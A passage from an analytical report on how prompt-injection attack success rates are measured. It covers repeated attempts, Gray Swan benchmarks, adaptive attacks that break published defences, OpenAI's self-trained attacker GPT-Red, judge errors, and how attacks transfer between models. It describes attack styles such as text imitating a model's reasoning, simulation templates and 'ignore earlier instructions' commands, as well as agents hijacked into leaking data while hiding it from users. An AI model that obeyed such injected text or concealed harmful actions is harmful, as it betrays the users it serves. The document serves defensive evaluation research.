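We can check this formula against published results. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which uses attacks from an earlier public competition. Gray Swan measured success within one, ten and a hundred attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reproduces the Opus 4.5 values from the chart in Anthropic's launch announcement, which are 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists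 prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same values and attributes them to a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

It is less certain which kinds of attack these values cover. The card has one chart for indirect injection alone and another that adds direct injection and jailbreaks. The title of Anthropic's launch chart, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", could describe either. The 4.7% rate may therefore include attacks by the user rather than indirect injection alone. This uncertainty does not affect the check on repetition, since all three values come from the same chart.

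The table compares the reported values with what the formula predicts from each model's single-attempt rate. All five models ran with thinking on.

| Model | 1 attempt, reported | 10 attempts, predicted | 10 attempts, reported | 100 attempts, predicted | 100 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | over 99.9% | 72.4% |
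| Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | over 99.9% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | over 99.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | over 99.9% | 87.8% |

The formula overestimates the success rate for every model. For Opus 4.5, its prediction is about 5 percentage points too high at ten attempts and 36 too high at a hundred, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. An average of 4.7% can come from a mix of scenarios in which attacks often work and scenarios in which they hardly ever do. Later attempts then add little, because the easy scenarios have probably been broken within the first few attempts and each counts only once, while most attempts in the hard scenarios continue to fail.

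Each scenario i has its own probability pᵢ that an attempt succeeds, and the success rate within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all scenarios. The curve of 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so this average can never exceed the value the formula gives for the average probability. In the small example of the email assistant, the success rate per attempt was 15%, so the formula would predict 80% success within ten attempts, but attacks succeeded in only 50% of the scenarios.

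A crude model in which some scenarios are harder to attack than others fits the results for Opus 4.5. If attacks never succeed in 37% of the scenarios and succeed 7.5% of the time in the rest, the success rate would be 4.7% at one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within a hundred. But the results fit equally well if attacks succeed 0.1% of the time in 41% of the scenarios and 7.9% of the time in the rest. Within a thousand attempts, the success rate would stay at 63% under the first assumption and reach 85% under the second. The three published values therefore cannot show whether the hard scenarios are safe or only take more attempts to break.

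Other kinds of dependence between attempts may contribute to the gap. Attacks in a benchmark often resemble one another, so when one fails, similar ones are more likely to fail too. An attacker who improves after each failure, by contrast, could succeed sooner than the formula predicts from his first attempt.

Anthropic's tests with Shade, also reported in the Opus 4.5 card, suggest that successes can be concentrated in a few scenarios. In coding with thinking on, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.3% of the time on a single attempt and 10% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate within 200 would have been about 45%. If all the successes came from a tenth of the scenarios, attacks in those scenarios would succeed about 3% of the time per attempt, and 200 attempts would almost certainly break each of them.

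The single-attempt rate and the rate for a persistent attacker can move in opposite directions. In computer use, safeguards cut the single-attempt rate against Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on from 14.2% to 9.1%, while success within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The last two percentages match 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so the rise may well be chance. Still, we see no sign that the safeguards helped against an attacker who could try 200 times. A customer who saw only the single-attempt rates would have concluded that the safeguards prevented about a third of attacks.

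Randomness in the model's output also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues repeatedly put 100 harmful requests to a model at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The average single-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual requests became much more varied as the temperature rose. At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a request that has failed once will probably fail again, whereas at a higher temperature the next try may well succeed. A test with one try per request would not have shown this difference.

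The public competition had this limitation because Dziemian and colleagues could not afford to evaluate each attack more than once per model. When they later reran a selection of attacks on the models where each had succeeded, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A recorded success therefore shows that an attack can work, but an attack recorded as a failure might still succeed on another try.

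### A later benchmark and comparisons between models

Gray Swan and its partners have since built a benchmark for indirect prompt injection from a round of red-teaming in 28 new scenarios. They selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across the target models. In the July 2026 card, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The most resistant model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

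The formula for independent attempts again overestimates success within 15 attempts. It predicts 38% for Sol and 3% for Opus 5, although the second prediction is imprecise because Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% is rounded. Sol's measured rate was roughly 15 times that of Opus 5 on one attempt but ten times within 15 attempts. A company can therefore make its lead over a rival look larger or smaller by choosing how many attempts to report.

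Comparing rates for different numbers of attempts is usually a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Anthropic points out that a single attempt against a rival's model, Sol, succeeded more often than 15 attempts against its own model, Opus 5. This comparison is sound because the extra attempts could only raise the rate for Opus 5. A lower rate for one attempt against Opus 5 than for 15 against Sol would not have shown which model was more resistant.

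Anthropic ran this comparison itself and published it with the release of Opus 5, so readers should check whether the conditions favoured its model. The rivals' public endpoints may have had safeguards that the Claude models lacked, but these would make the rivals look better, so they cannot explain Anthropic's lead. The choice of attacks is a more serious concern. Anthropic warns that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks. Training may also have affected the scores, because after the earlier competition the organisers gave developers the successful attacks on their own models. A developer who trained on them could improve its score on similar attacks more than its resistance to new ones.

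Small differences on this benchmark deserve little weight. The Decoder reports success rates within 15 attempts from the same chart of 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. If the benchmark averages over its 28 scenarios, one scenario can contribute up to 3.6 percentage points, so a single scenario could account for the entire difference between these models. The gap between 2.0% and 20.0% is too wide for one scenario to explain.

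### Errors in judging

A reported success is a judge's decision, and the judge may be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between the judge used in a test and the definition of success it is supposed to apply. For many injections, a program can apply the definition almost perfectly because it only has to check a simple fact, such as whether the agent sent a document to the attacker's address. Deciding whether a reply would have misled the user is harder, and testers often leave such decisions to a language model.

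False alarms distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose 0.5% of attempts succeed and the judge also counts 1% of the failures as successes. The measured rate would be about 1.5%, and two-thirds of the recorded successes would be false. If each scenario is attempted 200 times and false alarms are independent, the same judge would report at least one success in 87% of scenarios even if no attack had ever worked. Missed successes distort a low average less, because a judge that missed one success in ten would only lower 0.5% to 0.45%. But they can still lead a company to believe that nobody has broken a scenario when somebody has.

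In the browser test for the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Anthropic found that the judge sometimes raised false alarms but missed almost no successful attacks, so it considered the measured rates conservative. Erring in this direction is reasonable when a company reports on its own product, but it makes the size of an improvement harder to interpret, because false alarms can make up a larger share of the rate as successful attacks become rarer.

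### Attacks that the user would notice

The competition's concealment requirement lowered its success rates considerably. Dziemian and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Their second figure for Gemini, about 53%, appears to be the share of those attempts in which the reply also passed the second judge, since multiplying the two gives the published rate of 8.5%. The corresponding share for Opus 4.5 was 23.7%. Its published rate was 0.5%, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times the published rate. These calculations are approximate because a few scenarios used only one of the judges.

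Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to see only an agent's final reply. A log of the agent's actions may be available, but it is often too long and complicated to check. For example, an attack might make an assistant mark a message about a deadline as read. A user who learns this from the reply can mark the message as unread, but a user who isn't told may miss the deadline. It therefore makes sense to count hidden attacks separately when the harm is something the user can undo.

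Much of the harm that prompt injection can cause is irreversible. If the email assistant sends a private document to a stranger, telling the user afterward doesn't undo it. For an assistant that can send email, the rate of harmful actions therefore matters more than the rate of hidden ones. The competition's published rates understate the rate of harmful actions because they mostly leave out attacks that worked but that the agent revealed. Participants also had to satisfy both judges at once, and some might have triggered more harmful actions if they hadn't needed to hide them. Both points limit the claim by Dziemian and colleagues that their results are an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. A company testing its own assistant can avoid the problem by recording separately whether the agent took the action and whether its reply would have alerted the user.

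## How the test attacker's strength decides the result

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the system. Even if a company tests the right system, counts its attempts sensibly and judges each one correctly, another attacker may get a very different rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with no defences around it. A well-known published attack failed in every scenario, but an automated attacker that could revise its text after each failure succeeded in 75% of them.

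### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, attacked 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Three of the 12 add wording to the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four place a detector before or after the model, and two rely on something the attacker presumably doesn't know, such as a secret word that a model must repeat correctly. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed collection of old attacks, or against an automatic search that ignored how the defence worked.

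Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks by repeatedly proposing texts, scoring how close each came to working, and revising the promising ones. They used four kinds of search. The first uses the model's parameters to calculate which changes of wording should help. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and the third has a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts over many generations. In the fourth, people write the attacks, and more than 500 entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team chose the methods it thought most likely to succeed.

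The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The search raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model with extra training against injected instructions, from a reported 2% to 96%. Of the four detectors, PIGuard had the lowest success rate against it, at 71%. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already bypassed eight defences, with success rates above 50%.

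The table gives some results from AgentDojo, the public test suite. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the suite. The search could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario. The last column gives the median number of queries before its first success, excluding scenarios where it never succeeded.

| Model | Defence | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
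| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MetaSecAlign | none | 5% | 96% | 37 |

A weak attack can hide a defence's benefits as well as its failures. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it. Under the fixed attack, it appeared to do nothing for GPT-5 Mini because the attack's success rate was already zero. Under the search, the rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues write that defences of this kind gave no improvement over the bare model, which is true of Gemini but doesn't fit their figures for GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini too, and the 47% is uncertain because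 results varied considerably from run to run. PIGuard protected both models, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

These figures show that the defences can be broken, which is what the team set out to test. They are less informative about how much effort a criminal would need. When attacking a detector, for example, the search received the detector's confidence score after every try, which an outsider would seldom have. However, the attacks usually needed only a few dozen queries.

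People did better than the automated search. At least one competitor succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both had attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison is uneven, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that relied on this search alone would still have missed nearly a third of the scenarios that a crowd could break.

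### Repeating an attack and improving it

An attacker who fails can send the same text again or write a better one. CAISI tried both in an agent hijacking experiment it published in January 2025. The target agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date now. It was a good test subject at the time because it resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor and ranked among the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

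Red-teaming in a simulated office produced the new attacks, which raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. They also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack settings that they weren't designed for. The model's apparent progress was therefore progress against known attacks.

CAISI tested attacks aimed at five harmful actions, repeating each attack 25 times without changing it. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. It would have been nearly 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, so some of the attacks must have worked rarely or never. In those cases, an attacker would need a different text.

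A more recent experiment separates the two effects. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. In one, the attacker tried to get a model reviewing academic papers to accept a particular submission. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, but the defender had no record of earlier rounds.

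In the first round, the attackers succeeded in none of the contests against Opus or GPT-5.4 and in 1.0% of those against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. The abstract that Jain and colleagues published with the ICML conference gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. A company that stopped after one round would have reported a success rate of 1% or less for all three models.

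The extra attempts alone could explain these rises. Jain and colleagues therefore compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts with attackers that couldn't, and gave both 15 attempts per contest. The attackers with a memory won 13 of 36 contests, and those without one won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved a piece of code that the attacker had repaired. The test also used only three scenarios, and attackers without a memory could have a true success rate of almost 10% and still win none of 36. But the difference is too large to be chance, so 15 attempts without a memory are a poor substitute for 15 attempts by an attacker that learns from its earlier ones.

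Which model did the attacking also mattered. Each figure below is the share of 105 contests that the attacker won within 15 rounds.

| Attacker | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

With GPT-5.4 as the only attacker, GPT-5.4 and Gemini would have looked equally resistant. With Gemini as the attacker, Gemini looks more than three times as vulnerable as GPT-5.4. The attackers also found different weaknesses. Together, the three found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful texts against each defender as the best one alone, although they had three times as many contests. The agents in this benchmark had no real tools, and a success meant a forbidden output, such as a secret in a reply. The success rates therefore can't be applied to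 a working email assistant, but the choice of attacker probably affects test results there too.

### An attacker trained on many defenders

OpenAI went further and trained a model specifically to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the training, which started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It used about as much computing power as OpenAI devotes to the reinforcement learning of its recent products.

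GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defender models train against each other. Each round begins with an ordinary task from OpenAI's normal training, such as answering a question from search results. The training program picks a defender, a place where an outsider could plausibly write, and a harmful goal, such as sending out private data. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result, until it chooses to stop or runs out of time. It then submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering something an outsider couldn't reach. The defender then continues the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red gets a reward if the defender takes the harmful action. The defender gets one if it resists and also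 finishes the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing to work. The program then updates both models and starts another round.

The variety of defenders mattered because, in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several, it had to find each one's weaknesses. It began with blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions and later learned to write text that resembled the target's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues independently found the same weakness, which fits their evidence that a model identifies the source of text more by its style than by its label.

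OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares its new attacker, GPT-Red, with human red-teamers. On a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, none of which it had trained on, and human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. The human result alone would have understated GPT-5.1's weakness in these scenarios by a factor of more than six.

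The comparison is less decisive about whether machines are better attackers than people. If the 13% comes from the competition's records, as it appears to, the people were at a disadvantage. Dziemian and colleagues added GPT-5.1 only for the final wave, and it received fewer attempts than any other model. Competitors also divided their time among 13 models whose names they didn't know, whereas GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's earlier models, quite possibly including GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't produce.

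Their comparison among automated attackers is cleaner because all of them faced the same model in the same scenarios. GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without access to the target, did about as well as the human red-teamers. It did considerably better when it could test its drafts on the target, and GPT-Red, which was specially trained and had the same access, did better still.

Easy scenarios can conceal such differences. Wallace and colleagues also had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attack a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 Mini, with ten tasks that involved stealing data. The two made similar progress on the easier tasks, after which GPT-5.5 stalled and GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A test made up only of the easier tasks would have suggested that the special training added nothing. (GPT-Red also hijacked a live agent that runs a vending machine.)

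### What a failure rate of 0.05% means

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated and announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, "fails on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections". That is one success in 2,000 attempts, against an attacker that could break nearly every earlier model. The result is impressive, but it covers only direct injections from the same attacker that generated the training attacks.

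The 0.05% figure concerns direct injection, where the user is the attacker. A typical test gives the model an instruction from the operator, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and checks whether a user's message can override it. For the owner of an email assistant, indirect injection is the greater threat. On the copy of the public competition, which tests indirect injection, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. That rate was lower than for any earlier model in the comparison, but it could still be many times higher than 0.05%.

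The 0.05% is also an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in environments that OpenAI had kept out of training. If all the successes fell in 1% of those environments, about 5% of the attempts there would have succeeded. Some kinds of attack also succeed more often than the average. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of a set of direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1, but the 4.1% that succeeded is still about 80 times the announced rate.

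The most important limitation is the order in which OpenAI trained the two models. GPT-Red finished training first, and its training included no product later than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and afterwards used GPT-Red again to measure the result. This is a harder test than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red can revise its drafts during the test. But GPT-Red developed its general methods by attacking other models, and Sol had already been trained against those methods. A real attacker can study Sol as released and look for whatever its training left out. To imitate that, OpenAI would have to train GPT-Red further against the finished Sol and then measure again. OpenAI does plan stronger versions of GPT-Red, but for training later models.

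How well Sol resists a different attacker depends on how far its training generalizes. To test this, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also ran tests in which they excluded whole datasets, and the entire field of coding agents, from training. On these tests, the model's success rate as a defender rose to between just over 50% and 89%. Grading noise explains some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it, and the lower figure is far below 99.95%. The model also resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for the 2025 competition, apart from one apparent success that was a grading error. This is good evidence that the model resists those attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist the people who wrote them, because they would have tried something else against GPT-5.6.

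Results from outside OpenAI suggest that the improvement is uneven. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark of human attacks, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Anthropic's system card, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). GPT-Red reliably broke GPT-5.5, and Sol was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, yet the two models did almost equally badly against attacks from another source. A competitor published this comparison, and the models' public endpoints may have had different safeguards. It also measures indirect injection, so it doesn't contradict the 0.05%. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model that resists GPT-Red will resist other attackers too.

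Nasr and colleagues found that defences trained on collections of known attacks failed against new ones. They also note that in image recognition, training did produce real resistance when developers searched for the strongest attacks during training, although only to the types of attack they searched for. Training with GPT-Red is much closer to this than training on a fixed collection is, so Sol has probably become much harder to attack in the ways GPT-Red explores. Finding out how much harder it has become for anyone else to attack requires a test by an attacker who had no part in its training.

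### When a generous test sets an upper limit

Test attackers can be too weak, but several testers argue that theirs are stronger than real ones. Anthropic notes that its test attackers know more than real attackers usually do, and that real attackers risk detection when they keep trying. Dziemian and colleagues also note that their test attackers know more than real ones usually do. Wallace and colleagues say their test on the copied competition overstates the success of real attackers because it leaves out the protections around the model. On this view, real attacks succeed less often than the published rates.

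These advantages are all real, and some are large. Feedback is the clearest example. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attackers that couldn't see the defender's replies won none of their 36 contests. Someone who sends a planted email may be in much the same position, because he often can't see what the assistant did with it, unless he can practise elsewhere, for instance on his own account with the same product. Jain and colleagues also let the defender remember earlier rounds in some contests, and the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31%. An assistant that remembers a suspicious sender may therefore be safer than one that has no memory of earlier messages, which is the benchmark's usual setup.

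Knowledge of the target seems to matter less. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called MELON, which runs the model a second time with a hidden instruction and compares the two runs. Their search succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence, and still succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about it. CAISI's attacks also worked in settings they weren't designed for, and it concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment.

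Whether these advantages turn a test result into an upper limit is partly a matter of logic. Let T be the set of attacks that the rules of a test permit, and R the set that a real attacker could carry out. Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds. If the rules are generous enough that T includes everything in R, then

max s(a) over T ≥ max s(a) over R.

The best attack under the test's rules is at least as good as the best attack in real life. But testers don't measure the best attack under their rules. They measure the attacks they happened to find, for which

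s(found) ≤ max s(a) over T.

Neither the testers' attacks nor the best real attack can succeed more often than the strongest possible attack, but that shared limit doesn't show which of the two succeeds more often. The test result is an upper limit on real attackers' success only if the testers searched for attacks at least as well as any real attacker would.

The experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini show how much the two can differ. Any generosity in the original rules didn't make up for a weak attack.

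Even a large competition may stop too early. For all 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the competitors were running out of ideas. Some of that growth will have come from small variations on attacks that already worked. But for several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, successes began to climb faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found an effective, reusable strategy. If the competition had ended before then, the reported success rate for these models would have been lower, even under the same generous rules.

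A test can also give the attacker more than a real attacker has in one respect and less in another, in which case T no longer includes R. The competitors knew a great deal but, unlike a real attacker, couldn't follow up a first email with a second, so Dziemian and colleagues limit their upper bound to a single turn. Jain and colleagues mention that models used as automated attackers sometimes refuse, because of their safety training, to write attacks that a criminal would be willing to write.

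The upper limit is most believable for opportunists. Someone who copies a published attack onto a thousand web pages has little skill, no knowledge of the conversation and no feedback, so a strong test will overstate their chances, perhaps by a lot. Their success rate against GPT-5 Mini may be about 0%. For a patient attacker with access to the model, 75% is a better estimate, though it could still be too low. A company whose assistant handles valuable mail should expect some of these patient attackers.

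Some defences make the attacker's skill less important. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix their sequence of actions before reading any untrusted text, because in most of the chosen scenarios an attack on such a system is bound to fail. If the email assistant has already planned to open the latest message and summarise it, no wording in that message can add the step of forwarding a document, although it may still distort the summary. This protection comes from the design, so it holds against strong and weak attackers alike, but it suits only a limited range of tasks. An assistant that has to read an email to find out what to do next can't plan all its actions beforehand, so its test results will still depend on the attacker's skill.

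## How far attacks found on one model work on another

Attackers who practise on one model before attacking another, and testers who run the successful attacks from an old competition on a new model, both depend on how many of those attacks still work. In experiments, the share that still worked has ranged from 0% to 90%, depending largely on which model the attacks came from and which one they were tried on.

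### Source, target and transfer rate

The source model is the one on which someone found an attack, and the target model is the one on which someone tries it next. The transfer rate from a source s to a target t is

transfer rate (s → t) = (attacks that work on both s and t) / (attacks that work on s).

If 50 planted emails hijack an open-weight model and 10 of those also hijack the email assistant, the transfer rate is 20%. This is not the assistant's attack success rate, because it excludes every email that failed on the open-weight model.

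A transfer rate means little without two other figures. The first is how often unselected attacks work on the target. If 20% of all planted emails hijack the assistant, a 20% transfer rate means that trying them on another model first gained the attacker nothing. The second is how often the selected attacks work when repeated on the source model. An attack that succeeds half the time on both models will fail on the target in half of all single tries, so it will appear to have become less effective even though it works equally well on both.

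### Rerunning 2,679 attacks on 15 models

After their public competition, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran these attacks on the 13 models in the competition and on two that the contestants had never attacked, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 with thinking off. Four models that cannot read images received only the 2,449 attacks that did not involve a graphical interface.

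The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than the 0.5% to 8.5% seen in the competition because every attack in this set had already succeeded at least once. The order of the models also changed slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest to attack in the competition, but these attacks worked more often on Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier. Contestants had done especially well against Gemini in computer use, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded, but only 230 of the 2,679 attacks in this set came from computer use.

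Each model's total includes the attacks that contestants had found on that same model. This makes little difference for most models, but it matters for Opus. Opus's 2.5% rate is about 67 successes, which include at least half of the 44 attacks found on Opus itself. Without those, only about 1% to 2% of the attacks found on other models worked on Opus.

The table breaks the results down by source. Dziemian and colleagues give most of them as ranges.

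| Source model | Attacks in the set | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (repeated on the source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had broken the most resistant model worked on many others, while those that had broken a weak model mostly worked on other weak ones. This sounds reassuring for a company whose assistant runs on a resistant model, because attacks that a criminal develops on a weaker, freely downloadable model seem unlikely to work against it.

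None of the 276 attacks found on Qwen worked on Opus, but each was tried only once. In the competition, about 0.5% of all attempts against Opus succeeded. If each attack from Qwen had the same chance, all 276 would fail about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore shows that these attacks were not much better against Opus than an average attempt. It doesn't show that they were worse, or that none would have worked if an attacker had sent each one a hundred times.

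The scenarios may also account for some of the asymmetry. Contestants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, so its 44 attacks come from those and perhaps from the four pilot scenarios. Most models are probably easy to hijack in these scenarios. The 276 attacks from Qwen, at no more than nine per scenario, must come from at least 31 scenarios, and in at least 14 of these no contestant broke Opus. An attack from one of those 14 had little chance against Opus, whichever model it was found on. Comparing source models within the same scenarios would separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of the source model, but the published ranges combine all the scenarios.

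The figures at the top of the table are based on few attacks. With 44 attacks, the 95% confidence interval around the lowest rate, 44%, runs from about 30% to 59%. The interval should be wider still, because this calculation treats the attacks as independent and some are likely to be variations on one idea. But chance is still unlikely to explain why the attacks found on Opus worked so widely on other models. Across the whole set, 16% of attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with at least 44% of those found on Opus, if the published range includes Gemini 3 Pro, as it appears to.

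The table lists each attack under a model it succeeded on, which may not be the model it was developed on. Dziemian and colleagues warn that contestants may have adapted an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would inflate the transfer rates. Someone may also have developed an attack on Qwen, refined it, and then used it to break Opus, in which case it would be listed under Opus. The poor results for attacks listed under Qwen therefore don't show that practising on Qwen is useless.

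### Models that nobody had attacked

The attacks in this set succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% of the time against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model because 344 of the attacks were found on it. But even if all 344 worked again, excluding them would only lower its rate to about 37%, so the newer model clearly resists this set of attacks better.

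The 16% result for Gemini 3 Pro does not show how well it would resist the contestants themselves, since none of them had looked for its particular weaknesses. The 44 attacks found on Opus made up less than 2% of the set but supplied at least a third of the successes against Opus. A tester who had only the attacks found on other models would have missed those successes. Gemini 3 Pro may also have weaknesses that attacks found on other models do not reveal.

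Kimi K2 was vulnerable to 35% of the attacks with thinking off and 30% with thinking on. Contestants had attacked the thinking version, and the attacks they found on it count towards its 30%, so thinking may have helped by more than five percentage points.

### One contestant's template

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that people had reused with only small changes. They converted the text of each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, linked any two attacks that were very similar, and kept the groups that spanned at least three scenarios, which left five. The 63 attacks in the largest group presented the conversation to the agent as a simulation. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

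One contestant wrote all 63. One person also wrote each of the next three groups, which were much narrower, covering five to eight scenarios and five or six models. Nine people wrote the fifth group, which covered nine models but only three scenarios.

The large group shows that an attacker does not always need a new idea for each target. It is weaker evidence of how often a template will work on a model its author hasn't tried, because the analysis included only successes. The contestant may have failed with the same template hundreds of times, and the 63 successes may be due as much to persistence as to the template. No single unchanged text succeeded on all nine models. Still, templates of this kind visibly affected the competition. Successes against the open-weight models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 began to rise sharply at about the time contestants discovered these templates.

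### The same 630 attacks on six web agents

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar asymmetry in agents that operate websites. The benchmark uses copies of six well-known sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. It combines each of 18 ordinary tasks, such as finding a deadline in an email, with 35 planted texts, for a total of 630 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to the attacker's website.

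All six models date from 2025. The table shows how many of the 630 attacks worked on each model, and how many of those also worked, on average, on each of the other five. Korgul and colleagues state the averages for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and the rest are calculated from their full results. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks each model completed when nobody attacked it.

| Source model | Successful attacks (of 630) | Average transfer rate to the other five | Ordinary tasks completed |
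|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 82.5% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 70.4% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 68.9% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 55.0% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 51.1% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 39.1% | 67% |

Korgul and colleagues ran the same 630 texts on all six models, so each transfer rate measures only how much the texts that succeeded on one model overlap with those that succeeded on another. They conclude that attacks that succeed on more robust models transfer better, and that an adversary can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. However, they did not develop attacks on any of the models.

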